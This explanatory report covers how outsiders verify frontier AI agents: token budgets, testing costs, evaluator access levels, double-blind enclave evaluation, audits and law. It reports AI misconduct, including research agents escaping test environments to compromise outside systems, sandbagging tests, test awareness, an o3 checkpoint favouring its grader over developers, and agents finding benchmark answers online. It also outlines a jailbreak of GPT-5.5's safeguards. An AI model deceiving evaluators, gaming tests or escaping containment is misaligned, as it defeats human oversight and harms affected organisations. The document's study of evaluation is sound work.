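Outsiders cannot retrain a frontier language-model agent, meaning one built on one of the most capable models from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies keep the training code and weights private, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of training such a model at $50 million to $100 million. Outsiders can therefore check claims about these agents only by testing the finished system, if the developer allows it. Running an agent once through a set of test problems usually costs $20 to $3,000. But the result can be misleading, because an agent that fails with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one.

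A frontier agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools (such as a command line) and feeds the results back to it. It usually plans by writing out its reasoning and trying things, rather than by tree search as MuZero does. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually cap the number of tokens per attempt at a task.

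### How the AI Security Institute varied the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measured how much this cap matters. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model attempted each of 398 tasks ten times, making 23,880 attempts in total. In half of the attempts, the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct.

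The team used one simple scaffold for everything and made three changes to normal practice. It raised the token caps to between 5 and 30 million. When an attempt grew longer than 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary so it could continue. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, but the scaffold stopped it if it kept repeating itself.

The table gives the average gain from raising the cap. Where the usual cap is a range, the table uses the upper end. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the cap.

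| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual cap (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
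| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond their usual budgets. They reach this conclusion for TerminalBench partly because they raised its cap by only about a third. Scores on TerminalBench rose almost as much per tenfold increase in budget as scores on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. The FrontierMath result is also less certain than it looks, since a gain of 11.7 points on 12 tasks amounts to fewer than one and a half extra tasks solved.

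The starting point also explains an apparent contradiction between AISI's publications. AISI's summary of the work, *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks. That is the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, so it includes improvements that testers using the higher of the usual token caps would already have seen.

Hacking tests gave the clearest results. AISI had already tested ten models on 71 short hacking exercises with a cap of 50 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at the cap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million. In another study, AISI tested seven models on longer simulated attacks and found gains of up to 59% between 10 million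 and 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau.

Some of these gains look larger than a user would see, because an attempt counts as a success if any of its submitted answers is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each one was right, but only 9 when it was not. Counting only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback lowered scores on most benchmarks. The high-budget scores therefore show what an agent can achieve when there is a way to recognise a correct answer. That condition is realistic for hacking, where an attack either works or doesn't, but less so for medical advice.

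### Why a fixed budget hides more of what newer models can do

Longer tasks need more tokens. In hacking and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵏ, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long as another needs between five and ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This makes little difference to an old model that would fail those tasks anyway, but it can hide much of what a newer model can do. For example, AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a cap below 30 million tokens.

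AISI summarises the effect with the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. For the best models on the hacking exercises, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The higher budget also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper among models released over the previous year. AISI had earlier estimated, using the lower budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. Applying the same correction would shorten that to about 2.9 months, though the earlier estimate and the 60% figure cover different periods.

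McFadyen and colleagues also looked at individual tasks to see where the improvement came from. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and succeeded more consistently on five, but they used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. AISI notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Readers often cannot tell whether this problem affects a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 model announcements, papers and leaderboards, and 42 gave no token budget.

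### Comparing tokens with MuZero's simulations

In MuZero, the closest equivalent to an agent's test budget is the number of simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the trained Atari networks with different amounts of search. The average score rose until about 100 simulations per move, twice as many as in training, and then levelled off. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger with searches up to about a hundred times as long as those in training. A test with the same small budget for both would therefore have come close to MuZero's best results in Atari but missed much of its strength in Go. Similarly, a small budget is enough for HealthBench but not for the hacking exercises.

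The comparison between simulations and tokens is loose because every simulation does the same job, while an agent uses tokens for many things, including reading files and correcting mistakes. MuZero also finishes the game even with a small search budget, though it plays worse. A language-model agent stops when it runs out of tokens, so its failure may not show whether it could have completed the task with more. MuZero also gets only one try at each move, whereas AISI's agents could submit hundreds of answers.

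AlphaProof is a better match because it could keep trying until Lean accepted a proof, and it also solved more problems with a larger budget. But neither comparison tests AISI's finding about newer models, because DeepMind did not publish such curves for successive generations of MuZero or AlphaProof.

### What independent testers pay

A single attempt at a task is usually cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each on average. This paid for only one pass through a benchmark with each combination of model and scaffold. The team did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

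The cost of testing varies widely between agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) lists the cost of testing agents from this leaderboard on seven of its benchmarks. The median costs add up to $790 per agent. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning, the median was $140 and the maximum was $2,829. Agents that cost more to test don't always score higher. According to Hugging Face, one agent answered 28.5% of the GAIA questions correctly at a cost of $2,828, while another answered 57.6% correctly for $1,686.

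Longer tasks cost more. Hugging Face estimates that one pass through PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agents with 100 million tokens per attempt and five repeats, but the computing budget limited the test to fourteen problems.

AISI's hacking tests were relatively affordable. With a cap of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

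### Five repeats at three budgets

Suppose a university group wants to test one agent on GAIA at its usual token cap, at three times that cap and at ten times that cap, with five runs at each. The costs in the table are based on Ndzomga's median and maximum prices for one pass at the usual cap, assuming that cost rises in proportion to the cap.

| Token cap | Five passes, typical agent | Five passes, most expensive agent |
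|---|---|---|
| Usual | $700 | $14,145 |
| Three times as high | $2,100 | $42,435 |
| Ten times as high | $7,000 | $141,450 |
| Total | $9,800 | $198,030 |

The actual cost would probably be lower because many attempts finish before they reach the cap. If the higher caps did not increase spending, the fifteen passes would cost $2,100 for the typical agent and $42,435 for the most expensive one. Comparing several agents would multiply these costs.

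The group could also save money by testing only at the highest cap, then checking the logs to see which attempts succeeded before reaching each lower cap. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses this method, applying a $0.80 limit to completed attempts. In the example, the method would reduce the totals to $7,000 and $141,450. It assumes that the agent would behave the same way under a lower cap, which may be wrong if the agent knows its budget and plans around it.

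Another way to save money is to use fewer tasks. Ndzomga recommends keeping only those that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44–70% of the tasks and still ranks agents in nearly the same order. This works well for a leaderboard but poorly for a safety test, because the shorter test predicts an agent's score much less reliably and leaves out the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, where a new and dangerous ability would first appear.

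Even five repeats provide limited evidence about a single task. If an agent fails a task five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Eight failures out of eight lower that limit to 31%. Hugging Face calculates that eight repeats of the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard would cost about $320,000.

### When more compute does not help

Some studies found little benefit from extra compute. When Kapoor and colleagues compared models at lower and higher reasoning settings, the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This doesn't conflict much with AISI's results, because the high setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while AISI allowed 16,000 tokens per model call and millions per attempt.

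*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) provides stronger counter-evidence. In tests of ten models on a broad mix of tasks, longer attempts stopped helping after a point. Making several attempts at once helped less than it could have, because the agents often failed to recognise which of their answers was correct. AISI's scoring rule removes this problem by accepting any correct answer, which may be one reason AISI found larger gains.

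The benefit of spending more can also differ between tasks in the same field. *Beyond Success Rate* covers two security benchmarks. On Cybench, which tests attack skills, success rose with spending. On BOTS v1, in which agents investigate attacks by searching security records, the agents that spent most did not necessarily do best. They often paid for more searches after missing the crucial information.

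A tester has to pay for at least some high-budget attempts to find out whether a larger budget changes the result.

### Checks on developers' reported scores

Outsiders have confirmed some of the scores that developers publish. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested eight models, each from a different developer, on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In about September 2025, it compared its results with the reported scores.

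| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. For any one model, the test could have missed an exaggeration of several points, but the eight together are more informative. The reported scores are on average 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a 95% range from about 1 point lower to 2.5 points higher. Large, systematic exaggeration on this test is therefore very unlikely. (Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company had endorsed.)

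This is good evidence that the developers reported their GPQA results honestly, but GPQA is much easier to repeat than an agent test because it has a fixed list of questions and needs no scaffold or long series of actions. An accurate score can also understate what a model can do. If a developer and an outside tester both cap a test at 2.5 million tokens, their results may agree closely, yet both may miss abilities that appear at 50 million.

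### Why falling prices help less with the newest models

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), bases the 13-fold figure on prices since 2023. If GAIA follows the same trend, a score that costs $2,829 to reach today will cost about $220 in a year.

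A score usually becomes cheaper because a different model can reach it at a lower price. In the GPQA example, GPT-5.6 Luna was cheaper than the model that had reached 75% in January 2025. Checking a claim about the older model still means paying that model's price. The price of a given model sometimes falls, and Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release. But *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found only one case in its data where a proprietary model's token prices changed.

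Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025, though their estimates have wide margins of error. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and used more reasoning. In their example, prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much to reach as the old one did.

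Safety testers need results soon after a model's release, when its abilities are new and testing is most expensive. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate equivalent to a 75-fold drop per year. An outsider who waits a year for an affordable test may therefore learn about a dangerous ability only after many other people can afford to use it.

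### Universities and companies

The largest companies can easily afford such tests. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, it spends $40,000, the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, about every half minute. This spending covers far more than testing, but even the most expensive version of the GAIA example would cost less than Anthropic spends in three minutes.

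There does not seem to be a comparable recent total for universities. Hugging Face cites an older study in *Science*, by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, which found that companies' models in 2021 were 29 times as large as academic ones. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. These figures are about who could build large models and predate most of the recent growth in companies' spending. Hugging Face argues that the divide now extends to testing, because a laboratory that can afford to adapt a small model may be unable to afford to run the main agent benchmarks.

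University researchers can still run large tests if someone else helps to pay. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, based at Princeton University, received money from foundations and the university, and OpenAI supplied free credits for testing its models. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of every attempt, so other researchers can look for errors and cheating without paying to run the tests again. The team searched the logs itself and identified eight cases in which an agent had found a benchmark's answers online. To learn what the same agents could do with a larger budget, though, researchers would have to pay for new attempts.

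## Who is given access to closed frontier models

Some tests of a closed frontier model require the developer's cooperation, whatever the tester's budget. Anyone can pay to use the released version, which has safety filters and usage limits, but only the developer can provide an unreleased version, switch off the filters or show what happens inside the network.

Thorsten Holz argues in *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, August 2026) that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. Holz cites as an example disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had left their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but writes that outside them "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened".

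An organisation might find traces of a break-in in its own logs, but it could not learn from them what instructions the agent had or how often it had tried something similar. Reproducing the behaviour requires the research model. Some verification was possible, but only with the developer's permission. According to MINT Research's news digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, three investigators for the evaluation organisation METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

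### What evaluators receive

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into three parts: access to the model, information about it and time. It proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
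| AL1 (black-box) | Inputs, outputs and written reasoning; copies saved during training; a version without training to refuse; safety filters on or off | Main topics in the training data; the developer's standing instructions to the model; design of the safeguards; statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Further training on the evaluator's data; the probability of each output token; the filters' responses | Tool settings; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
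| AL3 (white-box) | All the values inside the network; training with the evaluator's own objective; the filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 gives testers much more access than customers get. If the public version of a model refuses to help with an attack, a tester cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or refused because of its safety training. The tester can find out by testing a version without that training.

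The token probabilities in AL2 make some measurements more precise. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question with probability 0.3. A tester who asks it 20 times will typically count between four and eight right answers, which gives an estimate between 20% and 40%. The token probabilities would show 30% after one query. They save fewer queries when an agent reasons at length before answering, because each attempt can take a different path.

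White-box access matters most if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report published with the model) describes tests by Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception in AI systems. One test checks for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving the model a reason to score below 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6%, so it did not appear to sandbag. But in 52% of these attempts, its written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that this might be a test of its behaviour, compared with none when it had no reason to underperform. The high score is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do if it did not suspect a test.

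Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access because a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Apollo would itself benefit from such access, but its GPT-5.5 results illustrate the difficulty. Charnock and colleagues cite studies of open models in which white-box methods found harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning had missed. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such methods on a closed model.

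Evaluators also have little time. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, compared with the four working weeks in AL1. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single rate-limited connection to the model.

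A limit on tokens per minute can stop a tester who has plenty of money. At AISI's highest token cap, five attempts at each of its 71 short hacking exercises could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. If the developer allowed one million tokens a minute, using them all would take about 12 days.

The three levels are useful for describing access, but their labels can mislead. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as including "minimal information", yet it covers the design and measured performance of the safety filters, which they elsewhere class as a substantial disclosure. They also had to rely on public reports of what evaluators receive, and evaluators may receive more or less under private contracts.

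### The unverified safeguards of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in 2026 shows that a check can fail even when the developer has agreed to it. AISI received a version close to the planned release and another that refused fewer hacking requests, which let it measure the model's skill. GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's long simulated attacks on a company network in one of ten attempts.

OpenAI planned to release the model to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. AISI also tested the safeguards, and after six hours of work its experts found a general way past them that produced prohibited answers to every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. According to the system card, AISI could not verify that the changes worked because the version it received for the final check had a configuration problem. Digital Watch's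 *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the same account from AISI.

AISI depended on OpenAI to supply a working copy of the final configuration, and OpenAI released the model without AISI checking that configuration. Neither cost nor a refusal by OpenAI explains this failure. The earlier attack had taken only six hours to develop, so another short test might have been informative.

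OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns with outside experts. It reports that the final configuration blocked every verified, high-severity attack on the hacking safeguards that the experts had found. But these attacks were already known, and KataGo's repairs showed that blocking old attacks is weak evidence of how long a new one would take to find.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were adequate. It adds that they may have been strong, and that OpenAI can monitor requests and ban accounts. But an evaluator's findings do not bind the company, so OpenAI could have released the model even if AISI had tested the final version and broken its safeguards again.

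### Testing without revealing the test or the weights

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If an evaluator sends questions through a developer's ordinary interface, the developer can read them, and they may end up in the training data of a later model. That model could then score well because it had seen the questions. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers are unwilling to hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to keep a test secret.

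Their paper describes a pilot test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which Google kept the model's weights and the code that runs it secret, while the evaluators kept their questions and the model's answers secret from Google. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange. OpenMined had tried a similar arrangement with Anthropic and AISI in 2024, but only with public material (the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset).

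The pilot ran inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. The owner of the computer can switch the enclave off but cannot read what is inside. Before sending anything secret, each side has to know what software the enclave is running, and a procedure called attestation provides this information:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
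2. As the software loads, the system computes a hash of each layer. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
3. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and a random number from the user, which shows that the report is new.
4. The user compares the hashes with those of the software they expect, and sends the secret material only if all of them match.

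This is enough if both sides can read all the software. Trask and colleagues give the classic example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that compares two numbers, confirm that the enclave is running it, and each enter their balance.

A model test is harder because Google does not want to reveal the code that runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading method. The proposed solution lets each side hide parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as those that add or multiply arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so a hidden section cannot pass the questions to Google, and AVERI could approve it without knowing what it calculates. The enclave runs the code after both sides approve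 it.

The pilot only partly followed this design.

| What could go wrong | Protection in the design | What the pilot relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Google's hidden code copies the questions | Hidden code can call only approved functions | Some of Google's code used proprietary functions, so AVERI could not have all of it inspected or checked against the list |
| The enclave runs altered software | Anyone can rebuild the software from public code and compare hashes | Outsiders could not independently reproduce each build of the operating system, because the process uses private signing keys |
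| Someone forges the attestation report | Each side checks the report for itself | Google's own services signed and verified the report |
| The owner of the computer reads its memory | The hardware encrypts it | The chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA, had to be trustworthy |
| Google loads a different model from the one it sells | None described | Google supplied the right weights |

An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud company that owns the computer, as long as that company does not collude with the chip maker. In this pilot the cloud company was Google, whose model AVERI was testing. Google controlled so much of the system that AVERI still had to trust it to some extent. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement. There is no sign that anyone leaked the questions, but *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum,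 2026) overstates the protection when it says that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

AVERI's questions in the pilot covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and its staff graded the answers. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with a few quantitative results, and nobody published a score. The public therefore did not learn from the pilot how safe Gemini is. Trask and colleagues took their figure of less than 5% extra computing time from NVIDIA and do not report measuring it themselves. They found that most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code.

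The test was also easier than testing one of the largest models would be, because Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family, fitted on a single H100 GPU. Larger models would need a cluster of connected enclaves. AVERI saw only the model's answers, so its access was black-box. The same technique could in principle let an evaluator run white-box tests without taking a copy of the weights, which may be more valuable than hiding the questions.

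### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator with deep access to one model can still miss the main danger, which might be in another model or in how the company operates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions.

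| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the audit can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, some internal documents and interviews with key staff | Find some errors in the company's claims about that system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to important systems, safety documents, computing records and staff in several departments | Repeat some of the company's own tests and assess its wider practices |
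| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with authority to examine any area of concern | Find subtle errors and look for deliberate deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough to understand all the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | Rule out significant deception by the company |

AAL-1 roughly matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first audits at this level. They expected AAL-2 to become practical in early to mid-2026 and recommend it as the next goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet audit at the two highest levels, partly because the necessary technology does not exist. The double-blind pilot would not count as AAL-1 on its own, because that level also requires staff interviews and a review of internal documents.

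Audits at the lower levels rely heavily on trusting the company. Suppose a company gives an auditor access to its public chatbot and a list of its other models. An AAL-1 audit could find that the chatbot's filters are weaker than the company says, but it would probably not discover an unlisted model that employees use with no filters at all. An AAL-2 auditor might notice more activity in the computing records than the listed models could account for, but the company could still deceive the auditor by falsifying those records.

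Systems also often change after they are tested. New instructions, tools or filter settings can alter the risk even if the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change. Under this rule, AISI's findings about the earlier GPT-5.5 safeguards would have expired when OpenAI updated the safeguards, and readers would have known that no current result existed.

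Many of the 48 people behind the proposal work for organisations that test or audit AI systems, so they stand to gain if companies commission more audits. Miles Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits can fail, as when accounting firms missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and they attribute such failures partly to auditors' dependence on fees from a few large clients. AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI companies, according to MINT Research, though it accepts free use of their models. Brundage, its director, has suggested letting companies pay for an audit but not choose the auditor.

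### Why developers limit access

Developers have several reasons for limiting access, and some are stronger than others.

| Developer's concern | Usual reply | How well the reply works |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could steal the weights | Keep them on the developer's servers and let evaluators work through a special interface, in a secure enclave or on site | Fairly well, though an interface that reveals internal values can help an attacker reconstruct parts of the network |
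| An evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards | Screen staff, record their activity and end their access automatically | Well for a few trusted testers, less well for large numbers |
| Competitors could learn trade secrets | Confidentiality agreements, redacted documents and limits on what each person sees | Partly, since people who work with several companies cannot forget what they have learned |
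| Knowledge of a weakness in the safeguards could leak | Secure storage and delayed publication | Partly, since a leak cannot be undone |
| Evaluations take up staff time and delay releases | Standard contracts and a single contact person | Well for routine tests, but a longer test may still delay a release |

The concern about trade secrets is realistic. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used token probabilities to work out the size of a commercial model's internal layers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) also lists security and confidentiality among the main obstacles to outside evaluation, although it argues for deeper access. Government testers have security problems too. In autumn 2026 AISI published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its own hacking tests, and an article on how it had since tightened the security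 of its evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers could offer AL2 now without much additional risk. Their best evidence is that companies have already provided most of its parts separately. OpenAI has let outsiders train its models on their own data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given details of their safeguards to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Charnock and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that because companies often agree to outside assessments that no law requires, the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. But a company that volunteers for a one-week test may have decided that a longer one would not be worthwhile.

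These concerns also do not explain every restriction. A developer can protect its weights just as well during a four-week test as during a one-week test, and the main drawback of the extra time is a later release.

### What the law requires

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, signatories should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, at least 20 business days counts as appropriate for most serious risks and methods of testing. Where relevant, evaluation teams should also receive the model's standing instructions, training data and earlier test results. They should be able to judge whether the safeguards work under attack.

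The Code does not define "appropriate" access to the model, but it refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, while acknowledging that others may read the Code differently. The Code explicitly calls for access to versions with the fewest safeguards when outsiders monitor a model after its release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should have the same access before release, because the security risks are similar.

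Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%…*, August 2026). Unlike most outside checkers, the Commission does not need an invitation from the developer.

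Illinois has passed a law that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo outside audits from January 2028 and publish summaries of the results, according to MINT Research. The audits will check whether companies meet their safety obligations, so they may not include new tests of what the models can do. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticises a US federal framework for testing frontier models because the government will not disclose the criteria, the companies involved or the "trusted partners" with early access. If that description is accurate, the public would be unable to check a favourable result under the framework.

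### Who can check a claim today

The developer's own staff can check almost anything, but their employer has an interest in what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. These outside testers are experts with no reason to flatter the product, although the two companies are competitors.

A few outside evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, work under agreements with developers. AISI and CAISI also test some models before release by agreement. These groups can check whether a particular version has a dangerous skill, and sometimes whether its safeguards hold. OpenAI says it supports assessors in publishing their work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Such a review can prevent leaks and mistakes, but it also lets the developer see criticism before the public does. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the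 necessary expertise already exists, but no system requires companies to use it.

Most university researchers, journalists and customers can test only the public product. Brundage and colleagues found that this was also true of most third-party evaluators in December 2025. These testers can still find flaws and publish them without the developer's approval. However, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that companies can restrict researchers' accounts and block the kinds of request that safety research requires.

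Even the evaluators with the most access cannot check some claims. Apollo Research suspects that a model could develop deceptive habits partway through training and then learn to hide them before anyone outside sees it. In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo compared copies of the o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. According to MINT Research, in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late copy sided with the system that graded it over its developers' wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier copy. Testing only the late copy would have revealed the behaviour but not its increase during training. Apollo wants outside assessors to examine intermediate copies, the training data and the developer's response to warning signs, but no developer appears to have opened a complete training run to them.
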